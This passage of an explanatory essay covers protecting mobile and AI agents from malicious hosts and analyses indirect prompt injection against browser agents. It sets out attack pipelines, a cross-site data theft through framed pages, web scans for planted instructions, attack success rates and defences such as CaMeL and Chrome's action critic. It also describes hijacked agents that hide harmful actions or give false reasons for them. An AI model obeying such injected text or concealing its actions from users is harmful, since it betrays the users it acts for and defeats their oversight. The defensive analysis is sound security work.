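4. At each later airline *i*, it computes *tᵢ* = MAC(*kᵢ*, *fareᵢ*) and *kᵢ₊₁* = *H*(*kᵢ*), then erases *kᵢ*.
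5. When the agent returns, the traveller recomputes all the keys from *k₁* and checks every tag.

Suppose the first airline offers $450 and the third is dishonest. The third airline can see *k₃*, but it cannot work backwards through the hash to *k₂* or *k₁*. If it changes the $450 fare to $650, it cannot compute a matching tag, so the traveller will notice. This property, called forward integrity, means that results the agent collected before reaching the first malicious host remain trustworthy.

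The guarantee weakens if the agent returns to a dishonest airline or later visits another that conspires with it. If the first airline is dishonest, it can copy *k₁* while the agent is there and compute *k₂* and *k₃* from it. On the later visit, the airline hosting the agent can use these keys to rewrite every fare from the first airline onwards and attach valid tags.

The tags also do not hide the fares from a rival that wants to undercut them. The agent could encrypt each fare with the traveller's public key, but then it could not read the fares either, and would have to return to the traveller's computer before comparing them.

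In a scheme by Günter Karjoth and his colleagues, the hosts protect the agent's results. Each airline encrypts its fare for the traveller and adds it to a chain of signed entries, built like a path history. According to Jansen and Karygiannis, if the agent returns to an airline, that airline cannot change its old entry without invalidating the chain.

This is true as long as the later entries remain in place. *Defenses against the Truncation of Computation Results of Free-Roaming Agents* describes how two conspiring hosts, or one host that the agent visits twice, can discard everything collected between the two visits. For example, the first and third airlines could remove the second airline's fare and continue from the first airline's entry, leaving the traveller with a shorter but valid chain. With a fixed list of airlines, the traveller could notice the missing fare. Agents that choose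 their own route make the most use of their mobility, but they have no such list, so the scheme protects them least.

Yee also considered asking a trusted third party to timestamp the results. This would show that a fare existed at a particular time, but the agent would have to stay at each host until the next timestamp was due.

### Checking how the host ran the agent

Even if the fares are authentic, the host might not run the agent's comparison of them. Farmer and his co-authors argued that a sender normally had no way to check whether a host had executed an agent faithfully, because checking would require knowing the right result, and a sender who knew it would not have needed to send the agent. Giovanni Vigna's execution tracing partly answers this by giving the sender the information needed to check the execution afterwards.

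Each host keeps a log of the statements the agent executes. For instructions that depend on outside information, such as reading a fare from the airline's database, the host also signs the information it supplied. Instructions that use only the agent's own variables need no signature, because anyone with the code can repeat them. When the agent leaves, the host provides a hash of the log, which commits the host to that version. A traveller who later becomes suspicious can request the full logs, run the agent again with the recorded inputs and compare each step. If United's signed log shows a fare of $450 and American's log shows the agent using $650 in its comparison, the traveller can tell where the figure changed.

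The method guarantees that a host can't secretly depart from the agent's code, provided somebody checks the logs. Jansen and Karygiannis point out that the logs may be large and numerous, and that nobody examines them unless something looks wrong. The method also doesn't handle agents that run several threads at once. It can't show that an input was true either, so an airline could invent a fare, sign it, and still have executed the agent correctly.

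Replication with voting can produce a correct result without a later investigation. The sender divides the task into stages and sends several copies of the agent. At each stage, the hosts compare the copies that arrive and pass on only those they consider valid. With five copies, three correct results can outvote two corrupted ones. The method also protects against a host that stops the agent or sends it to the wrong place, if enough copies avoid that host. It assumes that most hosts at each stage behave well.

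Running several copies of an agent suits a calculation that many computers can perform. It is less useful for buying a flight, because only American Airlines can quote its own fare, so five copies would all get the fare from the same source. If each copy could also make a purchase, the traveller might end up with five tickets.

An arrangement that needs fewer resources uses two agents that record each other's movements. Each agent tells its partner its previous, current and next hosts. The partner can notice an unexpected detour, but if an agent disappears between two hosts, the partner cannot tell which host was responsible. In *Security in Large-Scale Open Distributed Multi-Agent Systems*, Oey, Warnier and Brazier argue that an intact record of the route can identify the host that deleted an agent, and that others can then avoid that host. They consider the deletion itself impossible to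 prevent, so the 1996 conclusion still holds for any single agent.

### Hiding the agent's instructions

Environmental key generation, which James Riordan and Bruce Schneier proposed, hides some of an agent's instructions until the agent finds a particular piece of information. The agent carries the encrypted instructions and a hash of that information. At each host, it hashes the data it finds. If a hash matches, the agent generates the key from the matching data and decrypts the instructions. Until then, neither the host nor anyone else can learn from the code what the agent is looking for or what it will do.

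However, the trigger has to be hard to guess. Suppose the flight agent carries a hash of "Boston to Lisbon, 12 March" and visits an airline with 1,000 routes. The airline can find the trigger by hashing every route for every day of the year. That takes 365,000 attempts, which an ordinary computer can finish in about a second. A long phrase from an unpublished document would be a safer trigger.

Even with a good trigger, the protection ends when the host supplies the right data. Jansen and Karygiannis note that a host that controls the agent can alter it to print the decrypted instructions instead of executing them. This protection also conflicts with safe interpreters that refuse to run newly assembled code.

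Fritz Hohl proposed hiding the whole agent for a limited time. The sender scrambles the code and data so that an attacker would need a while to understand them, and the agent expires before then. This could protect information that soon loses its value, such as a traveller's $600 limit during a ten-minute search, but not a credit card number, which remains valuable long after the agent expires.

To set the expiry time, the sender has to know how long the scrambling will protect the agent. Jansen and Karygiannis found no way to measure this and no proven minimum for the work an attacker must do. The sender therefore gets a delay of unknown length, which a faster computer or a better analysis tool could shorten without the sender's knowledge.

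### Computing with encrypted functions

In 1998, Tomas Sander and Christian Tschudin showed that a host could evaluate certain functions, including polynomials, while the functions stayed encrypted. Their result challenged the assumption that a host must understand an agent's instructions to execute them.

Suppose the traveller wants a host to evaluate *f*(*x*) = 3*x*² + 2*x* + 5, where the host supplies *x*. The traveller uses an encryption scheme *E* in which multiplying two encrypted numbers gives an encryption of their sum:

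*E*(*a*) × *E*(*b*) = *E*(*a* + *b*)

It follows that raising *E*(*a*) to the power *n* gives *E*(*na*), because this adds *a* to itself *n* times. The agent carries *E*(3), *E*(2) and *E*(5), and the host's value is *x* = 4. The host computes:

- *E*(3)¹⁶ = *E*(48), since *x*² = 16
- *E*(2)⁴ = *E*(8)
- *E*(48) × *E*(8) × *E*(5) = *E*(61)

The host returns *E*(61), and the traveller decrypts it. The host knows that *x* is 4 and that the function is a polynomial of degree at most two, but it does not learn the coefficients or the answer. The encryption has to be randomised, so that two encryptions of 3 look different. Otherwise the host could encrypt small numbers with the traveller's public key until one matched.

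This disproves the general claim that a host must be able to read an agent's code. But the host can still run the agent as often as it likes. It can enter *x* = 0, 1 and 2 and get *E*(5), *E*(10) and *E*(21). It learns nothing from these while they are encrypted, but if it found out the three answers, it could solve for all three coefficients. In practice, a host might learn something from the traveller's reactions, for example by trying different prices and seeing which lead to a purchase. The host can also enter a false value, withhold the result or copy the agent. A copy of an encrypted agent is identical to the original, so encryption doesn't help to tell an agent from its clone.

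Repeated runs are especially dangerous if the hidden function produces digital signatures. A host that cannot read the signing key could still run the function on an order for 100 seats and get a valid signature. Later schemes built purchase limits into the signing function, so a signature is valid only for an order within those limits.

Encryption also prevents the agent from acting on the result immediately. Suppose the traveller wants the agent to buy a ticket if *f*(*x*) is below 70. The host has *E*(61), but neither the host nor the agent can tell that the encrypted value is below 70. If the agent carried the decryption key, the host could take it and decrypt the coefficients too. The agent therefore has to send the result home and wait for instructions, which removes much of the advantage of sending an agent.

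*Cryptographic security for mobile code*, from IBM Research, states that the method works only if the sender alone learns the result and the host learns nothing. If the host is to receive any output, the two sides must place some trust in a third party. The paper proposes an independent service, which they would need to trust much less than a host that can read the whole agent. The traveller would then have to find a service that both sides accept and that is available whenever the agent needs it.

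### Trusted hardware

Hardware can prevent a computer's owner from controlling everything in it. Yee proposed secure coprocessors, which are small protected computers attached to a host, and other researchers proposed smart cards. The sender encrypts sensitive code so that only the protected device can decrypt it. An airline that owns the host supplies fares to the device but cannot read its memory. An agent running on the device could carry a key, compare the fares and act on the result.

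A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip inside a computer, offers a different kind of protection. It can store keys and create hashes of the computer's hardware and software. The sender compares the hashes with the expected values to see whether anyone has modified the system. Farmer and his co-authors had allowed for this exception, writing in a footnote that assurance about a host's hardware and operating system would make it possible to ensure that the right program was running.

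Oey and colleagues considered trusted hardware the strongest protection in principle, but noted that requiring it on every computer would restrict an open agent system. Claessens and colleagues judged it too costly for many applications and noted that advanced attacks had already extracted secrets from smart cards.

The traveller still has to trust someone, but now it is the device's manufacturer, who does not sell flights. *On the Problem of Trust in Mobile Agent Systems* criticizes security papers for seldom defining what they mean by trust. Here it means believing that the manufacturer designed the device correctly, kept no copy of its keys, and made it strong enough to resist an owner with physical access to it.

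### Why mobile agents did not spread

Many researchers blamed security problems for the slow adoption of mobile agents. Colin Harrison, David Chess and Aaron Kershenbaum of IBM called security a "severe concern" in 1995, and according to Farmer and colleagues, they regarded it as the main obstacle to adoption. Biermann (2004), in *A Framework for the Protection of Mobile Agents Against Malicious Hosts*, likewise wrote that security problems had delayed the use of mobile agents on the Internet. She attributed a fall in the number of publications in the late 1990s to these problems. But she also reported that publications rose again in the following years, although many of the problems remained unsolved, so security can't be the only explanation for both changes.

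The security measures also took away some of the benefits of mobile agents. Jansen and Karygiannis recommend dividing a purchase between two agents. A mobile "window shopping" agent collects prices, and a second agent, which stays on the traveller's computer or another trusted machine, holds the private key and completes the sale. A dishonest airline that captures the mobile agent gets no authority to spend money. But the trusted machine has to be online for the purchase, and one of the main attractions of mobile agents was that the user could disconnect.

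Performance was a similar problem. A mobile agent can save time by replacing many messages over a slow network. But an agent that makes many hops has to be encrypted and decrypted at each one, and a safe interpreter usually runs it more slowly than ordinary code. Jansen and Karygiannis cite a comparison with remote procedure calls, in which a program stays where it is and asks a server to run a procedure. The faster method depended on the network delay, the number of messages and the overhead of moving the agent, among other factors. The comparison did not include the overhead of security.

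Ordinary programs could also do much of this work. A program on the traveller's computer can query three airlines over the network, and the airlines don't have to run anyone else's code. Claessens and colleagues acknowledge that web crawlers already helped people search many sites, although the crawlers needed a continuous connection. They quote a 1997 paper by Chess and his colleagues, which found that the individual advantages of agents "do not represent an overwhelming motivation for their adoption". Chess and his colleagues hoped instead for a general framework that would support many services at once. But each airline would have had to install the framework before there were many agents to use it, because few people would write agents until it was installed.

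Even supporters admitted that demand was weak. In *Bennet's Research Summary*, Yee conceded that mobile code had no "killer app", though he expected network delays to make it more attractive as computers became faster. In 2004, Vigna listed ten reasons why mobile agents had failed. They included that the agents could not keep secrets and resembled worms, but also that they performed poorly, were hard to develop and test, and lacked a common infrastructure.

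Security was probably the decisive obstacle to mobile agents that would carry money between competing companies. It explains less well why mobile agents also failed to become the usual way to build software for networks that belong to a single organisation. Farmer and his co-authors recognised that an organisation such as the US Department of Defense could arrange for its hosts to trust one another, which removes most of the malicious host problem. The more general reason seems to be that mobile agents offered too small an improvement over programs that stay in one place and exchange messages.

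### AI agents on a provider's computers

AI agents have brought the malicious host problem back in a simpler form. An agent that runs in a data centre does not need to move between computers, but its host still belongs to someone other than the user. If the agent books flights, the host's operator could read the traveller's passport number, copy the airline login credentials or change the agent's instructions. A dishonest employee or an intruder with enough access could do the same.

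Confidential computing is the current version of the trusted hardware of the 1990s. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP encrypt the memory of a virtual machine with keys that stay inside the processor, so the software managing the server can't read it. Nvidia has added similar protection to its graphics processors, which run the language models. Before sending any secrets, the user's software requests an attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that includes hashes of the loaded software. If the hashes match a version the user accepts, the user's software sends the secrets over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected machine.

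Jianwei Zhu and colleagues benchmarked Nvidia's H100 processor in 2024 and found that its confidential mode slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7 per cent. The extra time came mainly from moving encrypted data between the central processor and the graphics processor. Larger models had almost no slowdown because they spend more of their time calculating.

Attacks published in October 2025 show how far the protection depends on physical security. Researchers in Belgium and Britain built a device called Battering RAM from about $50 of parts. Placed between a processor and its DDR4 memory, it redirects memory addresses and defeats protections from Intel and AMD. Another attack, TEE.fail, works on the newer DDR5 memory with equipment that costs less than $1,000. It exploits the lack of randomisation in the memory encryption. The same data at the same address always produces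 the same encrypted value, so an observer can recognise repeated values. The randomised encryption in the polynomial example avoids this weakness. TEE.fail extracted keys for signing attestations, which would let an attacker present an unprotected machine as a protected one. It also used forged attestations to undermine Nvidia's protection.

Both attacks require physical access to the hardware, and Intel and AMD say that their protections are not designed to withstand such attacks. The protections are therefore a reasonable defence against an intruder who has taken over the provider's management software, but a weaker one against the provider, whose staff can open the server. An attestation also does not show whether the agent will behave well, since a model inside a protected machine can still follow instructions that a stranger has placed in a web page.

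Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust the hardware with the data. The addition scheme above can handle the polynomial, but a language model also needs many multiplications between encrypted values. In 2009, Craig Gentry described the first scheme that could compute any function on encrypted data. In Sander and Tschudin's method, the traveller hid the function from a host that knew the input, whereas with an AI agent, the traveller wants to hide the request from a provider that knows the model.

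Computing on encrypted data is still much slower than confidential computing. In *THOR*, a 2024 system, Jungho Moon and colleagues ran BERT-base on an encrypted input of 128 tokens, roughly a paragraph of text, in about ten minutes on a single graphics processor. BERT-base is a language model from 2018 with about 110 million parameters, and it classifies text instead of writing it. The models that control current agents are far larger, and they produce text one token at a time over many steps.

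Even with faster encryption, the provider could not act on the model's output, because it could not read an encrypted instruction such as "select the $450 fare". The traveller's own device would have to decrypt the instruction at every step and send the click to the airline. It would also have to stay online for the whole errand, as it would have in 1998.

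## Web pages that give an agent false instructions

Even on a trustworthy computer, an agent has to read web pages that strangers wrote. Any of these pages may contain an indirect prompt injection, an attack that NIST also calls agent hijacking.

### From page to action

Before each step, the model receives its context, which is all the text and images it can take into account. The harness assembles the context and carries out the actions the model chooses. For the Lisbon trip, this works as follows:

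1. The harness puts the developer's standing instructions and the traveller's request into the context.
2. The agent opens an airline's website. The harness adds the page to the context as plain text, a list of buttons and fields, or a screenshot.
3. The model chooses the next action from the whole context, including everything on the page that the harness kept.
4. If a review on the page contains an instruction, it may change that choice. Instead of selecting a fare, the agent might open another website.
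5. The harness performs the action in the traveller's browser. The browser attaches session cookies, small pieces of data showing that the traveller has logged in, so the website treats the request as the traveller's own.
6. The harness adds the result to the context, and the cycle begins again. The false instruction is still there and can influence later steps.

Developers mark which parts of the context came from the user and train models to give those parts priority. But the marks are themselves input, and training only makes a model tend to follow them. The fault isolation technique of 1993, by contrast, forced every write into the program's own segment of memory, even if the program tried to write elsewhere. Nobody has found an equivalent operation that lets a model read a sentence for its meaning but prevents it from following the sentence as an instruction.

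The agent can't ignore every instruction on a page, because ordinary pages contain instructions it needs to follow. An airline's form, for example, tells visitors to enter their names exactly as they appear in their passports, and the agent has to comply to finish the booking. A false instruction can have the same tone and wording, so the model has to infer whether the traveller would want the agent to follow it.

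People often can't see the false instructions, which may be in the page's code or in letters that nearly match the background. Chaikin and Sahib reported in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* that screenshots can also carry instructions that people don't notice. They work for Brave, which makes a competing browser, and they called the problem systemic across AI browsers.

The user may not notice the attack afterwards either. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that people tend to read only an agent's final message. A hijacked agent may leave the harmful action out of that message, or give a plausible but false reason for it. Most agents log their actions, but the logs are too long and complex for most users to check.

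### One agent across many sites

The same-origin policy, which dates from 1995, restricts the scripts in a page but not an agent that reads one site and types into another.

*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) presents an attack that exploits this gap. The attacker's page displays a page from another site inside a frame, and the user asks the browser's agent for a summary. A hidden instruction gets the agent to include the framed page in the summary and enter the summary in a form, which the attacker's page then submits. The attacker's scripts never need to access the framed page, because the agent copies the information into the form.

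This attack works only if the sensitive site allows other sites to frame it and accepts the user's cookies inside the frame. The attack also works in the other direction. A hostile advertisement inside an email site could use the agent to steal text from the surrounding messages, even if the email site doesn't allow other sites to frame it.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven browsers in January and February 2026. They completed the theft on ChatGPT Atlas in its Agent Mode, using test pages instead of real accounts. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet met the preconditions for a similar attack. Brave, Edge and Firefox had stronger security and gave their agents less access, but those agents could do less. Some browsers had other weaknesses, such as letting the agent read passwords that the page displayed as dots.

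The study examined what an attacker gains if an injection works and did not measure how often injections succeed. OpenAI declined the researchers' report because it did not contain a full end-to-end prompt injection attack, and that absence does limit what the experiment proves about the model. In the less restrictive browsers, however, the separation between sites depended entirely on the agent's resistance to false instructions.

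An agent's memory can also carry information between sites. Some of the agents mixed information from different origins, which Roesner, in a University of Washington article, attributed to the way they revise and compress what they remember. An agent might reject an instruction on a forum page but store a version of it without recording its source. On a later visit, the safeguards may no longer identify the instruction as coming from a stranger.

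Small breaches can combine into serious ones. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes how an injection alone can plant false information in the chat history. If the agent can also send data to outside servers, the attacker can obtain the history and any private data the agent's tools can fetch. Trail of Bits also found that many AI browsers were weeks or months behind on security updates to Chromium, the software they are built on, so an injection could lead the agent to a page that exploits an old bug.

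### What scans of the public web have found

Two studies published in 2026 searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for instructions aimed at AI systems. Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) covers several of the archive's monthly snapshots, each with two to three billion pages. Google's researchers searched for common phrases, used Gemini to judge whether each passage was out of place, and checked the results by hand. Most initial matches were harmless, because research papers and security articles quote the same phrases.

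The remaining passages included pranks, advice on how to summarise a page, and attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. One website lured agents to a page that sent them an endless stream of text. Google also found a few malicious instructions, some meant to steal data and others to delete the user's files. Most of these appeared to be experiments or pranks by individual website authors, and they did not use the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

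Google repeated the scan on later snapshots and found that the malicious category grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not release the number of pages, so the increase may represent very few new cases and is better evidence of growing interest than of a large threat.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million web servers, about half of the October 2025 snapshot, for 3,963 phrases. They reviewed the 27,860 matches and confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Those pages came from only 285 servers. Searching Censys and Shodan, two search engines for Internet-connected machines, brought the total to 15,387 instructions.

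The table shows their main purposes. One instruction can appear in several rows.

| Apparent purpose | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupt or corrupt an AI system's output | 8,894 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
| Detect automated visitors | 3,096 |
| Replace the task, for no clear reason | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Obtain secrets or hidden instructions | 13 |

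Most of these instructions are part of a dispute between website owners and the companies that collect their content. Site operators had placed 80.6 per cent of the instructions found in Common Crawl, while comments and other contributions by visitors accounted for 1.8 per cent. The attack in which a stranger plants instructions in a review on an honest airline's site was therefore rare in this sample. Air travel and banking sites also had comparatively low rates of instructions overall.

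About 87 per cent of the instructions were invisible to a person viewing the page. The Internet Archive had also saved some of the affected pages a year earlier, and 65.8 per cent of those pages already contained an injection then.

Neither scan could cover much content behind a login, so both missed most social media and private messages. A hostile site can also show its instructions only to AI agents and give the archive's crawler an ordinary page. Khodayari and his co-authors note that searching for known phrases misses new wording, other languages, disguised text and instructions inside images. Their count is therefore a minimum for one kind of attack. The average rate is also a poor measure of the risk from a targeted attack, since the attacker needs only one page that the victim's agent is likely to open.

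### How often the attacks succeed

To find out whether the false instructions already on the web work, Khodayari and his co-authors chose 100 of them and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four formats, which made 5,200 runs. When the pages were in plain text, the models followed the false instructions 3.9 per cent of the time, and the smallest models 8 per cent. The rate was 1.1 per cent when the format preserved the page's structure, probably because the structure showed that the text was hidden. Plain text takes less computation to process, but it leaves out that information.

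The closed-source models complied in only five of 800 runs. In six runs across all the models, the model identified the instruction as malicious but still followed it, so a warning from the agent doesn't prove that the attack failed. The experiment tested only summaries, and an agent that can click and type might behave differently.

Attackers who write instructions for a particular target succeed more often. Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition with the company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from late 2025. To succeed, an attacker generally had to make the agent take a specified harmful action without mentioning it in its final message. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios.

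The participants could see the earlier conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. Real attackers usually know less, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The bound applies to the people and methods in the competition, and a better attacker could exceed it.

Newer models resist these attacks much better. Gray Swan repeated the competition through August 2026, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes figures that Anthropic published in July, in which the success rate against Claude Opus 5 was 0.2 per cent for one attempt and 2.0 per cent within 15. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates were 3.1 and 20.0 per cent.

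The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in the 129 scenarios of Anthropic's browser tests. This is a large improvement, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, the result would be compatible with a true success rate of about 2.3 per cent. The scenarios also came from Anthropic, which makes the model and its safeguards.

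A more capable attacker can find weaknesses that people miss. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind used 16 AI agents to search for successful injections. The agents worked in eight teams, saw how the target responded, shared notes and copied promising ideas. They had up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios. With Gemini 4 Argon as both attacker and target, they succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 within 320. Three weaker Gemini models, given 150 attempts per scenario, never succeeded against Argon.

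| Target | Test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Dziemian and colleagues, per attempt | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Dziemian and colleagues, per attempt | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark, within 1 and 15 attempts | 0.2% and 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark, within 1 and 15 attempts | 3.1% and 20.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Kurakin and colleagues, within 150 and 320 attempts | 13% and 34% |
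| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | Kurakin and colleagues, within 150 and 320 attempts | 95% and 99% |

The tests in the table differ too much to rank the models. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the separate defences that surround Gemini in Google's products, and their agents called simulated tools instead of using a browser. The attacker's goal was also a harmless action unrelated to the user's task. A model may refuse to delete files because deletion looks dangerous, even if it failed to identify the instruction as a stranger's. A harmless goal removes that reason to refuse, so the test measures only whether the model can distinguish the instructions it should follow from those it shouldn't.

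Even results for the same models can conflict. In the Gray Swan figures, Sol was the most resistant of the three GPT-5.6 models and Luna the least. OpenAI's own test of indirect attacks put them in the opposite order, with attacks succeeding 3.77 per cent of the time against Sol and 2.94 per cent against Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

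Published rates also go out of date quickly, so high rates from older studies are weak evidence about the newest models. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic results in which browser attacks succeeded in 49.36 per cent of scenarios with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.29 per cent with Sonnet 4.6.

### What repetition does to a small rate

A low success rate can still produce a high overall risk if an agent meets many hostile pages. If each page succeeds with probability *p*, and the results are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* pages is:

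1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose *p* is 0.5 per cent and the agent reads 200 hostile pages:

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.367 = 0.633

The agent has about a 63 per cent chance of following at least one false instruction. At 0.2 per cent per page, the chance would be 33 per cent. These figures are illustrations, because the 0.5 per cent measured for Opus 4.5 was the rate per attempt by a competitor, not per hostile page on the web.

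The formula also makes the strong assumption that attempts are independent. Claude Opus 4.8 had a one-attempt rate of 0.5 per cent in the Gray Swan figures. The formula predicts 7.2 per cent within 15 attempts, but the measured rate was 5.5 per cent. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it predicts 38 per cent, nearly twice the measured 20 per cent. The likely reason is that some scenarios are easy to attack and in others almost every attack fails, so repeated attempts at a difficult one add little. Pages on the web would probably show a similar effect, because Khodayari and his co-authors found that 54 templates accounted for 95 per cent of the instructions, and a model that resists a template once will usually resist it again.

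An attacker who learns from failures can succeed more often than the formula predicts. Given 13 successes against Argon within 150 attempts, the formula predicts about 26 within 320, but the agents achieved 34. Chance could explain part of the difference, since there were only 100 scenarios.

One traveller is unlikely to come across 200 hostile pages by accident. At the rate found in Common Crawl, that would take about 25 million randomly chosen pages, and most of the instructions on them would be harmless to the traveller. The calculation matters more for the company that provides the agent, because if a million customers each came across one hostile page, a success rate of 0.5 per cent would mean about 5,000 hijacked agents.

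### Training and classifiers

One defence is to train the model on examples of injections so that it learns to continue with the user's task. Another is a classifier, a separate model that checks incoming text for likely attacks and can block it or warn the agent. Neither limits the agent's useful functions, except when it misclassifies harmless text as an attack.

Anthropic measured the effect in its browser extension with an automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each test environment. Against Opus 4.5 alone, 8.0 per cent of attacks succeeded. The rate was 7.6 per cent with the original safeguards and 1.4 per cent with improved ones.

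The main objection is that a real attacker can keep changing the text until it works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested twelve published defences this way. Many had stopped almost every attack in earlier evaluations, but each of those evaluations used a fixed list of attacks that the defence's designers could anticipate. When the researchers used language models to rewrite failed injections, the attacks' success rates rose above 90 per cent for most of the defences.

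Safeguards can still make attacks harder. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, reported by VentureBeat, at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6 per cent of the time without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. That is a modest reduction for an attacker who can make 200 attempts.

Classifiers also raise false alarms like those in Google's scan, because an article about prompt injection contains much of the same wording as an attack. A less strict classifier blocks fewer of these articles but lets more attacks through.

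### Separating the plan from the page

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, introduced CaMeL, a design from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich. CaMeL divides the agent's work between two language models and an ordinary program, and does not depend on either model recognising an attack.

The planning model receives the traveller's request but no web pages. It writes a short program that gets the fares from three airlines, selects the cheapest and buys the seat if it costs at most $600. A second model, which has no tools, reads the pages and returns values such as a price or a departure time. An interpreter runs the program. It labels every value with its source and permitted recipients, and checks these labels against a security policy before each action.

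A false instruction in a review can reach only the second model, which cannot open a website or send a message. The instruction also cannot add a step to the plan, because the plan was complete before the agent read the review. The labels solve part of the problem that Pirch and colleagues raised, because they are attached to the stored values and do not depend on how a model words its answer.

The review could still make the second model return a false price. The agent would then follow the correct plan but might choose a worse fare. If the user asks only for a summary, CaMeL can't prevent it from being misleading. CaMeL also requires someone to write a policy for every tool.

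On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77 per cent with its security guarantees, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system. That difference is small enough for many uses, but AgentDojo's tools return relatively tidy data. In a browser, the right action often depends on what the last page displayed, such as a new menu or an error message.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), Hanna Foerster and colleagues adapted the idea to agents that operate a computer screen. Their planner writes every possible branch in advance, such as one for a page with seats and another for a sold-out flight. On a standard set of computer tasks, the system kept at most 57 per cent of the performance of leading models. The guarantee therefore reduces performance much more in general browsing than it did on AgentDojo. A hostile page could also falsely show the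 flight as sold out and send the agent down the wrong branch of a valid plan.

### Chrome's action checker and limits on sites

Google's Chrome browser uses a looser form of this separation, which Nathan Parker of the Chrome security team described in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (December 2025). The planning model still reads web pages, but before the browser performs an action, a second model called the User Alignment Critic checks whether it serves the user's goal. The critic receives a description of the proposed action but not the raw page, so text on the page cannot reach it directly. It can reject the action and request another plan.

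If a review contains a request for the traveller's passport number, as in the earlier example, the critic receives a request for a flight and a proposal to send a passport number to a site that doesn't sell flights, so it should reject the action. This limited input makes the critic harder to deceive, but it also leaves out information. The critic would have difficulty rejecting a payment for a bad fare on the right airline's site, because the traveller asked for a ticket. Dziemian and colleagues deliberately chose harmful actions like this, which resembled the agent's existing task.

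Chrome also limits which sites the agent can use. The design gives each task one set of origins that the agent may read and another where it may also click and type. For the Lisbon trip, the agent might read a travel guide but type only on the three airlines' sites. A separate check, isolated from web content, determines whether to add a new origin. If the check works, an unrelated bank page never enters the model's context, and a hostile page can't control where the data goes.

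Like the same-origin policy, the limits do not prevent harm within a single site. They also depend on deciding correctly which sites a task needs. A task that starts with an open search may require many unfamiliar sites, and each one the browser allows gives an attacker another opportunity. Google's first version was simpler than the full design and tracked only the sites where the agent could type. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested Chrome with Gemini about two months after Google published the design and still found the preconditions for a cross-site attack.

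### Human confirmation

Chrome asks the user before the agent makes a purchase, sends a message or signs in with a saved password. It also asks before the agent visits certain sensitive sites, including banks. This lets the user stop an action that the automatic checks missed.

Approval fatigue weakens this defence, as it does in other systems that request approval too often. The request also has to be accurate. If the hijacked model writes the explanation, it may describe a fraudulent payment as a booking fee. The browser should instead take the recipient and amount from the payment itself, so the traveller sees where the $450 is going.

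The browser would not ask the traveller before some harmful actions. An agent can leak information by typing it into a search box or putting it in a web address, and neither action looks like a purchase or a message. If the browser asked about every search and link, the traveller would have to supervise the whole errand.

### Whether layered defence is enough

Supporters of layered defence expect every measure to fail sometimes. Suppose training lets through 2 per cent of attacks, a classifier misses 20 per cent of those, and an action checker misses 10 per cent of the remainder. Then 0.04 per cent of attacks would succeed. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, argues that a company cannot solve prompt injection once and for all. The approach resembles how companies handle spam and phishing, which people tolerate because filters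 stop most of both and companies keep updating the filters.

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently, and an attacker will look for text that passes all of them. Evidence suggests that failures overlap between models. Dziemian and colleagues took the 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 and tried them on other models, where between 44 and 81 per cent succeeded, depending on the model. Attacks that pass the strongest defence may therefore be especially likely to pass the next one. Layers that work differently, such as a classifier and a fixed list of permitted sites, should have fewer failures in common.

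Others regard the flaw as structural. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem might never be fully solved. Bruce Schneier wrote in July 2026 that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case, although he welcomed the improvement in specific cases. A commenter on his post objected that the paper he linked to concerned jailbreaks, in which users attack the model they are using, and that models with a different design might keep instructions and data apart. This is a reasonable objection to the word "impossible", but it doesn't help anyone using current models, which still process instructions and data in the same stream.

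Much of the disagreement arises because people have different tasks in mind. Kohlbrenner told the University of Washington that browser agents "aren't ready for the public", giving the example of a browser that holds the user's email and bank credentials. Access to email is especially dangerous because other services send password resets there. An agent that compares fares in a browser with no logged-in accounts puts much less at risk. An attack success rate of 0.2 per cent might be acceptable for that task, since a successful attack would usually result in a bad recommendation that the traveller can check.

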